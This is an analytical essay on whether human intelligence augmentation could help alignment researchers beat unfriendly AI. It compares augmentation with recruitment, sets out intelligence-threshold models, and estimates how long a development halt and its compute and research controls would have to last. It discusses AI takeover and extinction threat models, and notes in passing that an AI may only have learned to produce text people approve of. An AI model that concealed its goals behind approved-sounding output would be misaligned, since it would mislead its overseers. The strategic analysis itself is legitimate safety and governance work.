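The 10 per cent figure is probably too generous to augmentation. The children who scored highest may also have had more drive, stronger interests or more helpful parents, and their scores gave them access to special courses. A drug would supply none of these other advantages, and it would improve attention for only an afternoon, whereas the children had presumably been learning faster since infancy. The two groups also took different tests, and "tenure" did not mean quite the same thing in both. Still, the figure is useful as an optimistic case and allows a comparison with recruitment.

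### Recruiting instead

Benson-Tilsen's remark about being the 3,000th person in AI safety suggests a field of about 3,000 people. If a field's speed is proportional to its size, 300 average recruits would speed this one up by 10 per cent. If speed rises only with the square root of size, it would take 630. At $200,000 a year each for pay and expenses, they would cost $60 million or $126 million a year. Exceptional recruits would be a much better bargain, which fits Yudkowsky's advice. The estimates of scientific productivity given earlier suggest that about one professor in 80 is eight times as productive as the average, and 38 recruits that productive would be enough if speed is proportional to size.

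A pill that made researchers 10 per cent more productive, however, would cost less than recruiting more of them. At $1,000 a year per person, the whole field could take it for $3 million a year, and it would help experts straight away, while recruits might need years of training. Modest augmentation is therefore the worse option because present methods work so badly, and a real advance could reverse the result. Methylphenidate might give the three points, but if Bowman and colleagues' finding applies to research, the best people in the field would be better off without it.

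Some other ways to get more out of existing talent are known to produce large gains, or at least to be associated with them. The economist Michael Clemens has found that people who move from a poor country to a rich one can become several times as productive. A visa and a fellowship would probably help a gifted mathematician in a poor country more than any drug on the market. In the precocious-youth study, participants who had more advanced teaching in science and mathematics before university went on to achieve more in those fields, though the keenest children may also have sought out the most teaching.

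Augmenting researchers, like recruiting them, could also speed up the arrival of unfriendly AI. A person who learns enough about neural networks to make them safe has also learned a good deal about making them more powerful, and AI companies pay well. If half of the recruits end up building more capable AI, they leave less time to build Friendly AI.

### When a small gain gives a lead

Suppose alignment researchers would need *T* years at their present pace, and the deadline is *D* years away. If some improvement raises their speed by a fraction *a*, and the speed of ordinary AI developers by a fraction *b*, they finish first only if

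(1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*) > *T*/*D*

A modest gain in speed changes the outcome only when *T* is already close to *D*. If *T* is 22 and *D* is 20, a gain of slightly more than 10 per cent is enough, provided that the developers get none of it. If *T* is 40 and *D* is still 20, speed would have to double.

Nobody knows whether the race between alignment research and unfriendly AI is close, so the best way to value a small gain in research speed is by how much it changes the odds. Suppose unfriendly AI is 20 years away and alignment could take anywhere from two to 200 years at the present pace, with each doubling equally likely, so that two to four years is as likely as four to eight. Alignment researchers then have a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time. The table shows how many percentage points a 10 per cent gain in speed would add to or subtract from that chance, depending on who gets it and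 when.

| Who works faster | Starting today | Starting in 10 years | Starting in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers only | +2.1 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Alignment researchers, with AI developers gaining half as much | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Everyone equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI developers only | −2.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Two percentage points is about 14 times what extra funding for embryo methods added in the earlier example, although that example assumed a nearer deadline and allowed for the chance that the method would fail. The benefit shrinks quickly if the gain comes late, because it applies only to the work that remains. For example, a drug that takes ten years to develop adds nothing if the deadline falls in 2030. The benefit also disappears if AI developers adopt the same improvement.

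It would be hard to restrict a cognitive enhancement drug to alignment researchers. Other AI developers could buy it just as easily, and they have more money and probably stronger competitive reasons to take it. A fellowship is easier to restrict because a funder can award it only to people doing alignment work, though some of them may later change jobs.

AI companies have the most control, because they decide who uses a new model first. A company could give a new model to its safety researchers some months before giving it to the engineers who build the next one. If the model doubled the researchers' speed, six months of sole use would add six months of work. A drug that made them 10 per cent faster would take five years to add as much.

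## Whether greater intelligence favours Friendly AI over unfriendly AI

If augmentation makes everyone faster by the same proportion, alignment researchers are no more likely to finish first. Assuming that strongly augmented people arrive before unfriendly AI, and that AI developers can use the same methods, augmentation improves the odds if building Friendly AI depends more on exceptional ability than building unfriendly AI does. It worsens them if the opposite is true.

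### Two thresholds

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, argued in 2011 that Friendly and unfriendly AI probably require different minimum levels of intelligence, below which the chance of success is negligible. He thought humans seemed only just able to build an unfriendly superintelligence. Friendly AI is at least as hard, and it would be a surprising coincidence if both required exactly the same ability, so present humans may be able to build unfriendly AI but not Friendly AI. If Friendly AI took at least ten people with an IQ of 200, for example, today's researchers would have little reason to attempt it.

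Dai preferred to invest in cloning or embryo selection to produce people as able as von Neumann, and to try to delay AI until they had grown up. He thought human values would be more likely to have some influence on the future if this plan ended in disaster than if an AI project did.

He also suggested that the risk of building unfriendly AI by accident first rises and then falls with the builders' intelligence. A weak team can't build a superintelligence of any kind. A stronger team can build one but gets its goals wrong, and a stronger one still gets them right. Let *a* be a team's chance of making a superintelligence work, and *f* the chance that a working one is Friendly. The risk of an accident is then

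*a* × (1 − *f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that both chances rise with IQ along cumulative bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that *a* reaches 50 per cent at an IQ of 150 and *f* at 180.

| IQ of the team | Makes a superintelligence work | Builds unfriendly AI by accident | Builds Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 per cent | 2 per cent | Practically none |
| 150 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
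| 165 | 93 per cent | 87 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 180 | Almost certain | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 200 | Almost certain | 2 per cent | 98 per cent |

On these figures, augmentation that takes a team from 150 to 165 makes an accident much more likely, and the risk doesn't fall back to its original level until the team reaches 180. A small gain could therefore do harm even though a large one would help. How much the accident matters depends on what other developers do. If rivals are certain to build unfriendly AI anyway, the team at 165 raises the chance of a good outcome from almost nothing to 6 per cent. But if AI development has stopped, the same team should not try to build Friendly AI.

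The thresholds can also move. Results that once took a genius become exercises for students, so ordinary researchers may lower the threshold for Friendly AI by publishing what they find, just as cheaper computing lowers the threshold for unfriendly AI. Developments up to 2026 support Dai only on the threshold for unfriendly AI. Developers of ordinary human ability have built systems that prove theorems nobody had been able to prove, so a superintelligence looks more clearly within human reach than it did in 2011. Friendly AI has seen no comparable advance, but we would expect slow progress from a young field working on a hard problem, even if ordinary researchers could eventually solve it.

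### Whether more time would do instead

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, doubted that building Friendly AI required a large team of people with IQs above 200. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could do it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not in a "death race" against unfriendly AI, which he considered an easier problem. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves predictably with IQ above about 140.

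This estimate depends mostly on there being no race. With a deadline 20 years away, the same people would have to work between 2.5 and 7.5 times as fast. Muehlhauser may be right that ordinary brains are enough, but without a halt his estimate is hardly more encouraging than Dai's.

He considered four other effects of augmentation. One was that Friendly AI researchers might gain an advantage by keeping the method secret. He thought this would be very hard unless the method had a serious drawback, such as a 10 per cent chance of cancer, that only the most devoted would accept. A reader proposed that MIRI pay for its employees to use embryo selection, so that the first children to benefit would grow up caring about Friendly AI. But the staff could not keep other parents from using the same clinics, and their own children might prefer another career, such as playing the violin.

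Augmentation might also make more people recognise the danger. Muehlhauser was not convinced this effect would be large, partly because he knew too many people with high IQs who would welcome an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given thing, and it is highest for random noise.

Carl Shulman suggested to Muehlhauser that augmentation would make designers' understanding matter more in AI development, relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge. That should favour careful builders over those who rely on trial and error. Muehlhauser agreed but doubted that it would change the outcome.

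Muehlhauser gave the most weight to the effect on growth. If a powerful method of cognitive enhancement spread widely, science and the economy would speed up, and he leaned "sadly" towards the view that a slower-growing world has a better chance of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had argued that more people and money help unfriendly AI more than Friendly AI, because work on unfriendly AI is easier to divide among developers. Others thought growth would have the opposite effect. Muehlhauser called his thoughts quick sketches and expected to change his mind about some of them.

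### Time and wit

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom came to a more favourable conclusion about faster progress. He pointed out that accelerating everything equally would make no difference, since the same events would happen in the same order. Augmentation matters only if it speeds up some things more than others.

Bostrom separated state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, grows with the time people spend exposed to it. A step risk comes from a transition, and going through the transition faster does not reduce it much. As he put it, running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. If superintelligence arrives suddenly, the risk it brings is a step risk, and depends mainly on how well people have prepared. He thought the present state risk was low enough that delaying superintelligence by ten years would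 add little danger. If the state risk were 0.1 per cent a year, for instance, the delay would add about one percentage point of risk, and would be worthwhile if the extra preparation reduced the risk from superintelligence by more than that.

The same reasoning gives a preferred order for new technologies. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology because superintelligence could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the other way round. Augmentation should come before superintelligence if it leaves people better prepared, even though it also gives them less time.

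Bostrom thought the answer depended on what kind of preparation a dangerous technology requires. If a future weapon would give every later war a one in ten chance of destroying civilisation, nations would need to learn to live in peace before it was invented. They learn this largely from experience, so cleverer scientists would only make the weapon arrive sooner. Controlling a superintelligence is different because nobody can gain experience of an intelligence explosion until it is too late. Preparing for it takes foresight and theory, which more intelligent people can produce faster.

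Bostrom expected augmentation to speed up alignment research more than AI development, because controlling AI relies less on trial and error than building it does, so extra time is a poorer substitute for ability. If augmentation doubled the speed of AI development and tripled the speed of alignment research, AI due in 20 years would arrive in ten, but alignment researchers would have done 30 years' worth of work by then instead of 20. He added that more able people are more likely to see why the problem is important and would be better at putting a solution into practice. He tentatively concluded that augmentation was desirable.

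The conclusion depends on the assumption that greater intelligence helps alignment more than it helps unfriendly AI. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), an argument map of Bostrom's book, lists one reason to slow augmentation down, that it is itself a path to superintelligence, and one reason not to, that it prepares people for superintelligence. Both rest on Bostrom's principle that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

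According to *Superintelligence 27*, another of the reading group's summaries, whole brain emulation would probably make the first transition to machine intelligence safer, but humanity would then have to get through a second transition, to AI proper. If going straight to AI carried a 30 per cent risk, emulation a 10 per cent risk and the later move to AI a 20 per cent risk, the total risk of the longer route would be 28 per cent, only slightly lower than that of the direct route.

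### Benson-Tilsen's case for and against

Benson-Tilsen works on augmentation because he thinks it reduces the danger from AI, but he has also written the most thorough list of reasons why it might not. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, published in November 2025, he applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to detect bias towards the status quo. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so making people more intelligent probably reduces the risk.

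Dai's curve shows the flaw in the first step. In the table above, a team at 130 is far less likely to cause an accident than one at 150. If the most able people were somewhat less able, the world might never build a superintelligence, so a person could reasonably answer yes to Benson-Tilsen's question. If humans are now near the most dangerous level, a large change in either direction would make them safer, but a small rise might not. Benson-Tilsen gives another answer to the test in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, arguing that laws, professions and schools have adapted to people's current abilities, and that a sudden change could leave these institutions unable to regulate anyone.

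His argument from trial and error, which is close to Bostrom's, is better. Building a beneficial AI takes more knowledge than building a dangerous one, because far more designs produce a dangerous AI. Careless developers can also learn from failure, since an AI that does not work leaves them alive to try again. Builders of Friendly AI may get only one attempt at a superintelligence, so they have to work out in advance what others can learn by experiment.

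But a problem that needs exceptional thinking may still benefit little from additional thinkers. In the second essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that AI development can use new talent more easily than alignment can, because AI developers can tell whether a change has worked, combine improvements, and divide the work among many people. In alignment, a new idea is often a proof or an argument that some approach cannot succeed. He compares this to the question of whether P equals NP, where mathematicians have shown that whole families of proof strategies must fail. A newcomer has to understand most of those results before knowing where to look.

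He concludes that alignment benefits most from a few extremely able people, while AI development also benefits from many who are very able. A method that raised everyone's ability would produce more of both. If everyone gained 15 IQ points and the distribution kept its shape, the number of people above 130 would rise about sevenfold, the number above 160 about 43-fold, and the number above 175 about 110-fold, from roughly 2,300 to 250,000. So a general rise would favour Friendly AI more than it first appears, if the method adds as much at the top as in the middle. A method that only helped people catch up with the best would produce more of the researchers that AI companies can already use.

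Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen both assume that experiments contribute little to alignment. If the experiments of the 2020s lead to Friendly AI, exceptional ability will be less of an advantage, though alignment work will be easier to divide among ordinary researchers. If they do not, solving alignment will depend on theory, and very able people will matter as much as Bostrom thought.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that augmentation would weaken the case for advanced AI, which people want because they expect it to cure diseases and make everyone richer. If millions of geniuses were already doing these things, companies would have less reason to risk building AI and more difficulty justifying it in public. A richer society could also be more patient and watch AI developers more closely. One critic replied that companies build AI because they expect it to be cheaper than human geniuses, work longer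 hours and arrive much sooner, not because they fear a shortage of clever people. The last point is the most damaging, since a child augmented in the 2030s could not cure anything before the 2050s.

Augmentation would also make some kinds of AI research harder to control. Benson-Tilsen separates "Red" research, which scales up methods that already work, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Red research needs large data centres, which governments can find, whereas Blue research needs mainly ideas and an ordinary computer. Blue research would therefore gain more from intelligence and be harder to regulate. Passing a law, by contrast, depends on persuading unaugmented people and negotiating at their pace. Augmented people working on new methods could undo much of the benefit of closing data centres.

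He says he doesn't believe several of the arguments in his second essay, but that some give him pause. In a later post, *New cause area*, he writes that he thinks augmentation would help with existential risk, and adds, "But I'm not sure".

### Knowing when a solution works

The arguments so far mostly concern how fast people produce ideas, but Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on how well people judge them. In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, they write that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that suited them. Such people would still make mistakes, but their confidence would match their chance of being right, and a design they expected to work would work.

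If few proposed designs would produce a Friendly AI, better judgement of designs could help a team much more than better invention. Suppose one proposed design in 100 would work, and a team accepts 90 per cent of the good designs and 10 per cent of the bad ones. From 1,000 proposals it accepts 9 good designs and 99 bad ones, so an accepted design has about an 8 per cent chance of working. If the team produced good designs twice as often, that chance would rise only to about 16 per cent. If it instead accepted only 0.1 per cent of the bad designs, the chance would rise to 90 per cent.

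It is much less clear that intelligence brings better judgement. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has shown over decades that intelligence tests miss much of what people mean by rationality. In one of his experiments with Richard West, American students read about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles. About three-quarters wanted to ban a German car of this kind from American roads, but only about half thought Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. Students with high SAT scores were as biased as the others.

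Intelligence does correlate with many other aspects of rationality. Stanovich's broad test of rational thinking correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.7, which is high for psychology. But favouring one's own side is an exception, and it is probably the bias that matters most here, because the people judging a design for Friendly AI will often be the people who thought of it. Isaac Newton is a similar case, since he worked at alchemy for decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists.

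Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they mean people more intelligent than Newton, about whom nobody has any data. That is true, but their claim then depends on the pattern changing at a level where nobody has tested it. A programme could reduce the uncertainty by testing people for this kind of judgement. For example, it could ask them to predict which of many hard problems they had solved correctly, and give the decisions to those who were rarely overconfident. The same tests would be useful for ordinary researchers, and would take years less to set up than an augmentation programme.

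The benefit would also depend on the least careful team able to act. If ten teams each had an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting a fatal design, the chance that at least one did would be 65 per cent. Improving one team's judgement would leave the risk from the other nine at 61 per cent.

### Able people who build AI anyway

When somebody asked in 2011 why augmented people would not build unfriendly AI for the same reasons as everyone else, a defender of augmentation replied that the extra work needed for Friendliness would seem smaller to abler people, so they would be less tempted to skip it, and that the danger would be more obvious to them. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar argument about the leaders of AI companies, most of whom do not want to die. He thinks sufficiently intelligent researchers would recoil from superintelligence, just as people who know how HIV spreads recoil from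 a used needle even though they cannot see the virus.

The conduct of the field's present leaders counts against this argument. In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the following year. All three companies have kept building more powerful systems.

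A developer can understand the risk of building AI and still have a reason to continue. Suppose a company thinks its own AI would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and its rival's AI would carry a 30 per cent risk, and that the rival is 90 per cent likely to go ahead if the company stops. Stopping would leave a 27 per cent risk, compared with 20 per cent from building, so building looks safer. If the rival reasons in the same way, both build, although both would be safer if neither did. A more intelligent director would reach the same conclusion. Intelligence would help only if it made the companies better at reaching an agreement and checking that the other side kept it.

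A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* took the objection further, arguing that on a bell curve, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI, even though most must have heard of them by now. The reader inferred that the ability to see what matters and act on it has little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that this ability requires both intelligence and other, rarer traits, that a higher IQ still helps people with those traits a lot, and that a very intelligent person can partly make up for lacking them.

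The figure of 11 million is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone of any IQ works on AI safety. If a third of the field's roughly 3,000 people had IQs above 145, a person at that level would be about 250 times as likely as the average person to work in it. The number of people at that level who build AI instead matters more, and the reader's worry about that is justified. Benson-Tilsen expects AI companies to be better than most employers at finding and recruiting augmented people. He adds that children who grow up hearing both the warnings about AI and the salaries on offer may make the same choices as today's graduates.

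Neither Benson-Tilsen nor Muehlhauser expects Friendly AI researchers to keep a method of augmenting intelligence to themselves. Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting access would be largely unworkable, as well as unfair, because the same clinics help parents avoid disease in their children. Without a restriction, some augmented people would go into Friendly AI research and some into other AI research, and the balance between the two would change only if Friendly AI research benefited more from its share.

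An augmentation programme could also speed up rivals' AI development before any augmented person has done any work. If one country began a large programme and did not share it, another might hurry its AI development to avoid falling behind. AI companies might also hurry, to finish before augmented people could replace them or persuade governments to stop them. With an embryo method, this reaction could begin as soon as the programme was announced, some twenty years before it produced any benefit.

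### Sanity and values

Yudkowsky and Soares are not very worried about the values of augmented people. Such people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive seem to share the ordinary human concern for others. They would need to become only intelligent enough to design a Friendly AI, so they would not have to remain stable while becoming millions of times more intelligent.

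Some critics see a double standard in trusting augmented humans more than AI. They argue that if we can't trust an AI because nobody understands how it works inside, we can't trust a person with an IQ of 300 and the usual human desire for status either. And if a person's values can survive such a large increase in intelligence, an AI's good behaviour might too. The usual reply is that people already care about one another, whereas an AI may only have learned to produce text that people approve of. That is a good reason to trust slightly augmented humans more than a superintelligence, but it becomes weaker as the augmentation increases, and weaker still for methods that alter the brain directly.

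Studies of Swedish conscripts found that men who scored higher on intelligence tests at about 18 were less likely to develop schizophrenia later. This is mildly reassuring about Yudkowsky's early fear for the sanity of augmented people, because it suggests that higher intelligence within the ordinary range does not itself make people less sane. It does not show that a brain with an unprecedented combination of genetic variants, or with a million electrodes, would be healthy.

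Benson-Tilsen is more worried about character and circumstances. The first parents to use a controversial method may be unusually willing to ignore other people's objections, and may pass this trait on to their children. The children might grow up resented or persecuted. They would also be used to being cleverer than everyone around them, so they might trust their own judgement on AI too much. If they mixed mostly with one another, they could all make the same mistake. More generally, he worries that augmentation would raise the abilities that tests can measure without raising wisdom. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

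Even a low rate of bad character would matter in a team building a superintelligence. If each augmented person had a 1 per cent chance of wanting to seize power, a team of 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one who did. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the fear of a power grab is reasonable. They would choose visibly altruistic people, put them in a well-designed institution and raise their intelligence only slowly.

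If the augmentation method works on adults, developers can choose altruistic people to augment. With an embryo method, they can judge only the parents, and would have to wait to see how the children turned out. In the 43-year example, the augmented people finish a Friendly AI in 2069, but they would finish in about 2088 if the developers first produced a lightly augmented generation and watched it reach 18 before conceiving the strongly augmented one.

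## Halting AI development to give augmentation time

Most forecasts made in 2026 imply that the augmented adult who finishes a Friendly AI in 2047 would be too late, and that the augmented child who finishes in 2069 would be far too late. There is a limit to how much augmentation can be sped up, so people who still hope it will help want to delay unfriendly AI instead. The best known of them is Yudkowsky, who argued in 2006 that augmented people would probably come too late.

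### How Yudkowsky came to recommend augmentation

In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted researchers to start on Friendly AI immediately, and he thought a worldwide agreement to give up AI was impossible. But in March 2023 he called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, writing that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions.

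Yudkowsky later summed up his advice in an online discussion as "back off and augment". He denied another writer's claim that he believed people could solve alignment on paper. He thought theory alone would fail, and that experiments on AI too weak to be dangerous would also fail, because nobody could be sure the results would hold for stronger systems. When a reader asked how augmented people would do better, he answered that they could solve the problem however they liked. He had some guesses, but he thought any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder". Another reader objected that no science has worked this way, since many physicists who could never have invented quantum mechanics did useful work once they had learned it.

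His plan starts with the biological problem of making trustworthy people more intelligent. Others in the discussion thought he had reinvented the AI companies' plan to hand alignment over to something smarter, but that plan starts with making intelligent machines trustworthy, which is the alignment problem itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their full proposal in chapter 13 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 13*. In the supplement, they call for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time", and admit that the ban would provide only a finite amount of time. They suggest augmentation as one way to use it. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that augmentation is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it cannot "run alongside AI development". They consider it the most promising option they know of,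 but are very uncertain whether it would work and want humanity to try others too. They invite people who dislike augmentation to support the ban anyway and argue about the rest later.

This is consistent with the time-lag argument. If *H* is the length of a halt, augmented people can now build Friendly AI in time if

*M* + (*A* + *E* − *O*) + *R* < *D* + *H*

Yudkowsky still believes that the left-hand side is larger than *D*. In 2008 he hoped that ordinary researchers would finish before the deadline anyway, but he has since lost most of that hope, which leaves *H* as the way to close the gap.

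Likewise, in the comparison with a cyborg horse, nobody could have built the horse in time to compete with the Model T, but its engineers could have taken as long as they needed if governments had closed the car factories. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *If Anyone Builds It* that augmentation research could itself speed up AI development. If scientists partly understood how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the discovery before the biologists had finished with it.

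A halt also looks more practical than it did when Yudkowsky imagined a lone programmer building an AI in a basement. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, points out in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that training a leading model takes months in a data centre that uses as much power as a small city. Three companies design the chips, one in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of them, and one in the Netherlands builds the machines that make them. Governments could watch these few companies much more easily than they could watch every programmer.

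### How long the halt would have to last

The required halt is the total time augmented people need minus the time ordinary developers need. If developers are five years from the deadline, the augmented adult who finishes after 21 years needs a halt of 16 years, and the augmented child who finishes after 43 years needs one of 38.

Those totals are single examples, so the table gives ranges. The figures are rough judgements based on the dates and training times discussed earlier, and the low end of each range assumes that almost everything goes well.

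| Method | Developing the method | Growing up and training | Research | Halt needed if the deadline is 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult methods | 10 to 30 years | 1 to 5 years | 5 to 20 years | 11 to 50 years |
| Embryo methods | 10 to 25 years | 18 to 26 years | 5 to 20 years | 28 to 66 years |
| Whole brain emulation | 30 to 80 years | Up to 1 year | 2 to 10 years | 27 to 86 years |

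The range for emulation is the least reliable. Scientists published a wiring map of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and of a fruit fly's 140,000 in 2024. If the number of neurons they can map keeps growing at that rate, they will reach a human brain in about 2106, which is where the 80-year figure comes from. The 30-year figure is a guess that better microscopes and automated image analysis will make the work more than twice as fast.

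The halt can begin at any time before the deadline, but the ranges hold only if work on augmentation begins now. If governments stop AI development and nobody funds augmentation for ten years, the halt has to last ten years longer.

The halt might also slow the augmented researchers down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four members of MIRI's staff, is the most detailed draft treaty. It would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Augmented researchers could still study existing models and train small ones. If Friendly AI turned out to depend on experiments with large new models, they would need an exemption, and other countries would have to believe that they were not using it to get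 ahead in AI. An emulation project would face a similar problem, because it would need many of the chips that inspectors were watching.

### What people were proposing in 2026

Few of the 2026 proposals come close to these lengths. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the American government to support international work on the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a halt. Their request resembles what *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, calls an Off Switch, meaning the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work whether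 or not anyone has yet decided to stop it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November he proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the wait is meant to give researchers time for safety testing and better security. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would wait longer if progress by January did not satisfy him.

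A short wait can add up if it applies to every generation of models. Suppose developers produce a new generation every six months and need ten more to reach the deadline. A 90-day wait after each would move the deadline from five years away to about seven and a half, if developers did no useful work while waiting. Each wait would have to last about 19 months to give the augmented adult enough time, and nearly four years for the child.

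Amodei opposes a longer stop, and in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that leaves them out. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everybody. The question matters for augmentation because a pause that left out any capable developer would end long before an augmented child grew up.

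The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind several of the forecasts discussed earlier, asked for more. Its *AI 2040*, published in July, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan would give the world roughly a decade of slower, more open development, in which researchers could solve alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Ten years would be enough for many kinds of research, but the augmented adult would finish seven years too late, and the augmented child would be three or four years old in 2040.

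In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that it would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new government department had hired staff and written safety rules, and would punish violations of the ban with up to 20 years in prison. A permanent ban would give any method of augmentation enough time, but it would also forbid augmented people from building a Friendly superintelligence unless Congress changed the law. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. President Trump had told the United Nations the day before that he wanted no part of international AI regulation.

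Only the MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, proposes a halt that could last long enough for augmentation. They want a halt that could last for decades, because they think five years might greatly reduce the risk but still not be enough. The United States and China would lead the agreement, locate the world's AI chips and inspect how people use them. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

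### Whether the halt would hold

A halt is harder to sustain the longer it has to last. If a treaty has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, it has a 72 per cent chance of lasting 16 years and a 46 per cent chance of lasting 38. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, the figures fall to 44 and 14 per cent.

History gives some support to both the hopeful and the pessimistic figures. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But North Korea withdrew from it and built a bomb, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ warfare programme after joining the treaty that banned it. The world survived these violations, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a single successful violation of an AI treaty would destroy it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that governments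 would have to monitor and enforce the ban strictly, and would be willing to if their leaders understood the danger. Bourgon compares that understanding to how Reagan and Gorbachev came to see nuclear weapons as a threat to their own countries as well as to their enemies.

A partial halt would not give augmentation nearly enough time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in a couple of years.

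Better algorithms could undermine a halt even if everybody obeyed the limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. If a dangerous AI would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, a thousand times the proposed limit, it would fit under the limit in a little over six years. Their treaty would therefore also ban research into more capable general AI, a measure they dislike but consider necessary. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

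A 38-year halt would need a very effective research ban. If the ban cut progress to a fifth of the usual rate, the limit on training would last about 31 years, long enough for the augmented adult but not for the child; at a tenth, it would last 63 years. Sudden advances could shorten that. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, and two more discoveries of that size would cut the 63 years to 27. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

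Chips would also accumulate. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, examines the AI Futures Project's plan, which holds back software but lets countries keep building data centres. Under the plan, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2040, an explosion that would have taken a year might therefore take less than a day. To guard against this, the plan lets each side destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, since it would lose its own data centres in return and the cheater might already have copied its AI elsewhere.

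The MIRI draft has a milder version of the same problem, because it lets people keep their chips, and make more, to run existing models. If computing power grew tenfold every five years and the halt broke down after 16 years, the resulting intelligence explosion would be about 170 times as fast. Governments could avoid most of this speedup by limiting chip production too.

How much the build-up matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a halt. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. If the risk is only 10 per cent, a failed halt could do a lot of harm. Most people who want a halt to give augmentation time are close to the first view, so this objection is unlikely to change their minds, but it should worry the governments they need to persuade.

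### Whether a halted world would still need augmentation

Ordinary researchers could also use the years of the halt, and they could start immediately. If they would solve alignment in 40 years, an augmented child who would solve it after 43 years adds nothing. The case for augmentation therefore depends on how much longer than 43 years ordinary researchers would take.

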